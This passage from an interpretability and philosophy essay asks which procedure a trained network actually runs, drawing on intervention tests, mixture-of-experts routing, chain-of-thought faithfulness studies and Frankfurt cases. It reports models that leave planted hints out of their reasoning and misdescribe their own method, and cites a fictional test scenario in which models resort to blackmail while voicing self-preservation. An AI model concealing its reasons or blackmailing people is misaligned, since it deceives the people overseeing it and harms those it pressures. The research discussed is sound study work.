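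If the active parts must themselves support the counterfactuals, the backup heads' capacity to do more counts too. The model calculates these heads' outputs for every sentence, and they would respond to the loss of the name movers through the same weights already in use. In Olympia, a separate machine would have to start. A head whose output is exactly zero is a borderline case, like the open switch in the AND gate, but the model still calculates that zero and passes it to later layers.

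The full counterfactual requirement includes everything the backups would do, and this affects which algorithm the network implements. Wang and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. If we treat the name movers alone as the last step, then disabling them should leave both names with equal scores. But the correct name still scores higher, so the network does not implement the simple algorithm under that mapping. It might implement one with a backup for the last step. We could also treat the name movers and backups together as a single step.

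The "completeness" test that Wang and colleagues propose is close to this requirement. A circuit, meaning the set of heads that supposedly does the task, is complete only if it still behaves like the whole network when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit of 26 heads, which includes the backups, matched the network well when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for removals that would expose a difference, they found a difference as large as 3.09 points, or 87% of the original gap.

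One could object that a machine table should not have to cover damage. McGrath and colleagues point out that such removals never occur in ordinary use. A weaker requirement would cover only activity that some input can produce, which is how Geiger and colleagues describe interchange interventions. This would rule out setting a head to an arbitrary value, but the table might still have to cover the backups, because the name movers presumably have no name to copy in a sentence without names, and we could insert their activity from that sentence into one about Mary and John.

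### A pathway that only the intervention uses

An intervention can also make a network use a pathway that it does not use in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing activity along one direction can alter the output as if a feature had changed, even though the network does not normally use that direction to carry the feature to its output. The change combines activity that is disconnected from the output with a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

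Three units are enough to show how this can happen. A feature of the input is either 1 or −1. The unit *r* carries this feature to the output. The unit *u* also records the feature but has no effect on the output. The unit *w* could affect the output strongly, but it is 0 on every input. The output is *r* + 2*w*.

If we copy *u* alone from one run to another, the output does not change, and the same is true of *w*. But suppose we rotate the activity of *u* and *w* by 45 degrees, so that one coordinate is (*u* + *w*)/√2, and copy only that coordinate:

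| Run | *u* | *w* | *r* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, feature −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source, feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base, with the rotated coordinate from the source | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output now matches the source's output. The swap works equally well in the other direction, so this coordinate would score 100% as the place where the network stores the feature, even though *r*, which actually carries the feature, still has its old value. The alignment map here is a rotation, which is linear, so restricting researchers to linear maps would not prevent the mistake. Testing *u* and *w* separately would help, as would checking whether the altered combination ever occurs on a real input.

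Ahmad and colleagues note that others have contested the claim about dormant pathways, and Wu and colleagues wrote a reply to it. In the example, a critic could fairly say that the pathway through *w* is a real part of the network and that the intervention gives real control over the output. That control would be enough for an engineer who wanted to change the network's answers, but it would not explain how the network had arrived at them.

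If only actual activity counts, *w* is not part of the computation, unless holding a value of 0 is itself a kind of activity. If active parts must support the counterfactuals, we still have no reason to include *w*, because *r* alone explains how the output would have changed with the input. Under the full requirement, *w* belongs to any algorithm that has a variable for it, since the table must specify what happens when *w* is 1. But an algorithm without *w* also gets every input right, so the successful swap cannot show that the network uses the rotated coordinate to implement the algorithm in its ordinary runs.

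### Experts that do not run

Backup heads run on every sentence. Mixture-of-experts models contain parts that do not. In such a model, some layers have several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token. Suppose a layer has eight experts and the router chooses two. It gives each expert a share of 100%, picks the two largest shares, and scales them up so that they total 100% again. To keep the arithmetic short, let each expert produce a single number:

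| Expert | Router's share | Does it run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | None |
| 2 | 5% | No | None |
| 3 | 45% | Yes | 4 |
| 4 | 5% | No | None |
| 5 | 3% | No | None |
| 6 | 15% | Yes | 8 |
| 7 | 12% | No | None |
| 8 | 5% | No | None |

Experts 3 and 6 get weights of 75% and 25%, so the layer's output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. The other six experts calculate nothing for this token, so replacing all their weights with random numbers would not change the layer's output. Unlike these six experts, the backup heads make small contributions all the time.

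Someone who counts only actual activity would include the router's calculation and experts 3 and 6. If the active parts must support the counterfactuals, we can add that the router would have chosen differently given different shares, for example choosing expert 7 instead of expert 6 if expert 7's share had been larger. But what expert 7 would then have calculated depends on idle weights, so it falls outside the computation, like the halving instructions in a program that only adds one. The full requirement includes all eight experts. These verdicts, too, extend the positions to a new case.

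The unselected experts resemble Olympia's stopped copies more closely than the backup heads do, with the router in place of the floats and chains. For each token, a layer uses two of its eight experts and leaves six idle. There are 28 possible pairs, so a model with 32 such layers has about 2 × 10⁴⁶ possible combinations for a single token, and uses one of them. Under the full requirement, scrambling an unselected expert changes the program the model is running, just as cutting the idle 0 wire did in the lever machine.

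Unlike Olympia's copies, which never run in the case Maudlin describes, an expert that is idle for one token may run for the next. Over a long enough text, all eight will probably run. As with the linked counter, which parts are active depends on the period we consider.

Removing an expert also raises the problem of pre-emption. If we set expert 3's result to 0, the layer's output falls from 5 to 2. But if we take expert 3 off the router's list, the router chooses experts 6 and 7, with weights of about 56% and 44%. If expert 7 produces 1, the output is about 4.9, and expert 3 seems hardly to have mattered. In this case the replacement was certainly idle before the removal, because expert 7 had not calculated anything.

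The same model could also run on hardware that computes all eight experts' results and multiplies six of them by 0. Its outputs would be identical, but every expert would run. The hardware affects which counterfactuals the active parts support, as it does in processors that start executing a branch before determining whether it is needed. Expert 7 would already have computed the result that the layer would have used if the router had selected it.

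## What makes a procedure a trained system's own

Intervention tests can leave several candidates for a network's own decision procedure, so researchers need another reason to choose one. Many language models now write out a candidate in plain English before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, is a series of steps that leads to the answer.

This text could be part of the procedure, because a model uses everything it has written so far as input when it writes each new token. It could also be like the pointer on the lever machine, which moves with the work but does none of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's account of its method was wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60.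 When asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one.

That description came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce it. When the reasoning comes first, researchers have to test both whether the answer depends on the text and whether the text mentions everything else the answer depends on.

### Cutting the reasoning short

One test interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. Lanham and co-authors used it in 2023. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied it to two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from unfinished reasoning:

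- They stopped the model and asked for its answer.
- They trained a probe to read the answer from the model's internal activity.
- They gave the text so far to another language model, which said what answer it had reached, if any.

On multiple-choice questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues compared how the probe's accuracy and the outside reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

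Text that follows an early answer may still matter. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a model that first answers 1,200, then subtracts a dragon's reach and corrects the answer to 200. Forcing an answer before the correction would have missed the change. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) truncates the text to find the point after which the answer is settled, which comes well before the end. But as *Drop the Act* points out, forced answering shows when we can extract an answer, not whether the written reasoning caused it.

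### Inserting errors

Changing a step tests whether the model relies on what it has written. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model:

1. Take a question that the model answers correctly in at least three steps.
2. Change one step, for example by altering a number or asserting a wrong answer.
3. Delete everything after that step and let the model continue.

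The model may reach the right answer without mentioning the error, correct the error openly, or end up with a wrong answer. Jia and Mu sorted 21,238 continuations:

| Task | Usual accuracy | Ignores the error | Corrects it | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

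The inserted errors differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also compared tasks using the same kind of error. When the error was a changed number, 64.5% of continuations on BBH's multistep arithmetic ended in a wrong answer, about 16 times the rate on the school problems. The written steps therefore seem to matter more when the task is hard for the model.

The distinction between ignoring an error and correcting it is much less reliable. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort the continuations. That model classified from 4.0% to 89.2% of the continuations without a wrong answer as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. A wrong answer is easier to identify, but the inserted step may not have caused it.

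The result also depends on which part of the text we change. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) kept every step correct but replaced the last line with a wrong answer. Across 500 trials, the model gave that wrong answer 63% of the time and the right one 28%. With the last line removed, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 6% when given only the question. So the model could often work out the answer from the steps, but it usually copied the last line when there was one. A test that changes the steps and leaves the final answer in place could easily make useful steps look irrelevant.

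### Planting a hint

Researchers can also plant an influence outside the reasoning and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and co-authors arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. This lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that Chua and Evans found DeepSeek-R1 mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning.

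*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced one of 12 open models. An acknowledgment of the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, in both in about a third, and in neither in 11.8%. How candid a model appears therefore depends heavily on whether we read its reasoning or only its answer.

A hint can influence a model's reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it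 continue 100 times.

The model gave the hinted answer more often when it was given more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. So the text helped produce the answer but left out one of the reasons for it.

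A related test starts from the reasons the text does give. *Position* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful if the model's behaviour on altered inputs matches the rule that the reasoning implies. If a model rejects a loan application and its stated reason is that the applicant's income is too low, we can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. This applies the counterfactual requirement to a model's description of itself. But a rule can fit every decision we test without guiding any of them, as with Quine's two grammars.

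### Resampling single sentences

Edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, so its reaction may tell us little about its usual behaviour. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid handwritten edits by having the model write the alternatives. They go back to the start of a sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. They keep the continuations in which the new sentence means something different, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence. The sentence's importance is

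Σ p′(*a*) log₂ [ p′(*a*) / p(*a*) ],

where p(*a*) is the share of runs that end in answer *a* with the original sentence, and p′(*a*) is the share with a different one. Suppose 80% of runs answer "19" and 20% answer "20" with the original sentence, but only 30% answer "19" without it. The importance is then about 0.84 bits. If the sentence made no difference to the answers, it would be 0.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, for a total of 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which eventually led it to 19. Resampling showed that this sentence greatly improved the chance of a right answer. Forced answering did not reveal the sentence's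 importance because the model still had to do the calculation.

Across 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more on this measure than calculations. A calculation may be essential but have little effect when resampled, because the plan already made it almost inevitable.

Removing a sentence once may not remove its content either, since the model can write the same thing later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the content no longer came back, using a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing plans had more effect. They also tried adding sentences that might discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences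 with similar meanings that the model itself had produced in that context sometimes prevented blackmail altogether. If a handwritten edit doesn't change the decision, that is therefore only weak evidence that the reasoning does not matter.

### When the answer survives

Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. If we delete the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12. The step may have done nothing. It may also have supported the answer independently while the model remembered it. Or the model may have started to rely on memory only after the deletion, as with backup heads.

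*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that a model with several routes to an answer could look as if its steps were decorative. It also tries to estimate the number of routes. If there are *k* independent routes, each sufficient, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them. Removing a step changed the answer 37% of the time for the model MiniMax, which the paper takes to imply about three routes.

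This estimate does not follow. If three routes were all working and any one was enough, disrupting one would never change the answer, so the figure would be 0%. A figure near a third would make sense if the model used only one of the three routes each time, chosen at random. It would also make sense if there were one route and about two thirds of the steps had no effect on the answer.

We can learn more by checking whether the model had another route to the answer. In the experiment with wrong last lines, the model answered correctly only 6% of the time from the question alone, so it had no good alternative to the written steps. On the school arithmetic problems, Gemma could probably work out many answers again from the question, so ignoring an inserted error does not show that the original steps had no effect on the answer. To test whether they did, we would also have to disrupt the other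 route. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully handle answers with several sufficient causes.

### The intervener who never acts

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in deciding when people are responsible for what they do. The traditional principle of alternative possibilities holds that someone is responsible only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* traces this principle back to Greek thought. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, used an example to argue against the principle.

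In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to interfere. He watches Jones's face, which always twitches before one kind of decision and never before the other. If Jones were about to choose differently, Black would force him, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating his brain. But Jones chooses what Black wants for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had been absent. Frankfurt argues that what removed Jones's alternatives "could have been subtracted from the situation without affecting what happened." He adds that a machine could take Black's place.

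The obstacle can even be part of the person. Fischer (1997) discusses Matthew, who saves a child. Matthew is so prone to guilt that he could not have refused, but guilt plays no part in his decision, so he still deserves praise.

The resulting view in Fischer (2012), *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, is an "actual-sequence" model of responsibility, which still uses counterfactuals. Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people control an action when it comes from their own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". To test this, we hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated and ask how it would have responded to different reasons. Jones's ordinary deliberation would have responded to a good reason to refuse, even though Black would then have stepped in. A hypnotic command might not have responded to any reason.

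This closely resembles the view that the active parts of a machine must themselves support its counterfactuals. Black resembles the outside monitor that would force a computer back into a fixed sequence of states, or the metal blocks that would jam the copies of Klara. Each removes alternatives while idle, without changing what happens. The copies of Klara are different because they supply the right alternatives. Nobody appears to have compared Frankfurt's case with Olympia in print, though both literatures are large and someone may have done so.

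Neil Levy comes close with a case that is more like the copies of Klara. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* introduces an intervener who stands ready to *help* someone act. Suppose a woman's arm is paralysed, but an implant would move it whenever she decided to raise it. Until she decides to, the implant does nothing, yet it seems she can raise her arm. Levy concludes that idle interveners can affect what people are able to do, so we cannot simply disregard Black. Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* defends Frankfurt's cases against this argument.

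Levy may be right about abilities, but that would not undermine the claim about what produced an action. The implant helps explain why the woman *could* have raised her arm, but not why she left it still. Similarly, the copies of Klara may give Olympia as a whole the ability to follow the program, but the rods on the arm explain the actual run, and they do not respond to the water. If we apply Fischer and Ravizza's approach to Olympia, Klara's program is not the procedure that produced that run. This does not settle what Olympia experiences, since judgements about praise and blame need not apply to experiences such as toothache.

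The approach also inherits the problem of deciding where a mechanism begins and ends, since Jones and Black together form a mechanism that always produces the same action. A language model may be using both its written steps and a remembered answer, and we have to decide whether these are two mechanisms or one.

Fischer and Ravizza also need an account of what makes a mechanism someone's *own*. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) explains that, in their view, people must take responsibility for a kind of process by seeing themselves as the agents of what it produces. It is unclear whether a network can do this. If we treated a model's self-description as the nearest equivalent, Claude 3.5 Haiku would own the method of carrying digits, which it described but did not use, and not the method it used.

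### Selection by training

A system's history might be a better guide than its self-description to which procedures are its own. Ravizza's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and Control*, argues that responsibility depends both on a person's pattern of responses and on the history behind it. For a trained network, the relevant history could be its training. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but many philosophers say only pumping is their function, because pumping is why hearts persisted. By analogy, a procedure is the network's own if training kept it because of what it did.

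This would exclude some of the stranger results of intervention tests. If a unit or pathway never affected the output during training, training could not have kept it for its contribution to the output, even if a researcher can now use it to change the answer.

Training usually adjusts a network according to its outputs, so it cannot favour one of two procedures that give the same outputs on the training examples, unless one is easier to learn. An unrestricted alignment map can match the same network to many algorithms, and training does not select one of these descriptions. The training history can therefore exclude parts that did nothing, but we must still choose between descriptions of the parts that did something. Training has a similar limitation with written reasoning. If it rewards only right answers, it may keep useful steps, but it does not directly remove idle ones.

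A more basic objection is that history may be irrelevant to what a system is doing now. If the weights of a new network were set at random and happened to match those of a trained network, the two networks would respond identically to every input and every intervention. If only training can make a procedure a network's own, the randomly set network has no procedure of its own, although it reaches its answers in the same way. It seems better to say that both follow the same procedure and that training explains why one has it. This fits Tucker's distinction between what a component computes and what it ought to compute.

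### A stored answer and a learned shortcut

A stored answer makes the difference between the two accounts clearer. Suppose a program calculates 36 + 59, stores the result, and displays 95 whenever it gets the same question again, but calculates the answer to any other question. When it displays the stored answer, its adding machinery is idle but ready to run if the question changes, so the program is roughly an ordinary version of Olympia.

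If ownership depends on the mechanism that actually operates, the program's procedure on the second occasion is to recognise the question and retrieve the answer. Its earlier addition is part of why it now displays 95, but it isn't adding now. Frankfurt discusses a man who makes a decision but acts only because a threat terrifies him. He may be responsible for the decision but not for the act, because the decision played no role in it. The program's earlier calculation did play a role in what it now displays, so we can credit the program with having worked out the answer on that earlier occasion.

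If ownership depends on training, an answer that a network memorised during training would be its own, because training kept it for being right, but an answer that a programmer typed in would not. This seems too strict about the programmer's answer, since the system retrieves it in the same way. The training account also allows a procedure that ignores its input. If every training example for the odd/even task were 1, 1, 1, training could produce a network that always outputs "Odd", "Even", "Odd". Fischer and Ravizza would deny that such a mechanism gives an agent control. But replaying the answer would still be what the network does, so a network's own procedure need not respond to reasons.

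A learned shortcut is harder for the training account. A network trained to recognise cows might see only photographs in which every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. It could then learn to answer "cow" whenever the ground is green. We can identify this procedure by changing the pictures. If we replace the cow with a horse, the answer stays the same, but if we replace the grass with sand, it changes. The mechanism responds to green ground, so checking for green ground is the network's own procedure, even though it is a poor way to recognise cows.

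Training kept this procedure because it gave the right answers, but cows and green ground always appeared together in the training photographs, so we can't tell from those answers which of the two training selected it for detecting. Suppose the network is shown a cow on a beach and answers "no cow". This is a mistake if training selected the procedure for detecting cows, but the procedure is working correctly if training selected it for detecting green ground. The designers would call the answer a mistake because they wanted a cow detector, but the network would follow the same procedure whatever they had wanted.
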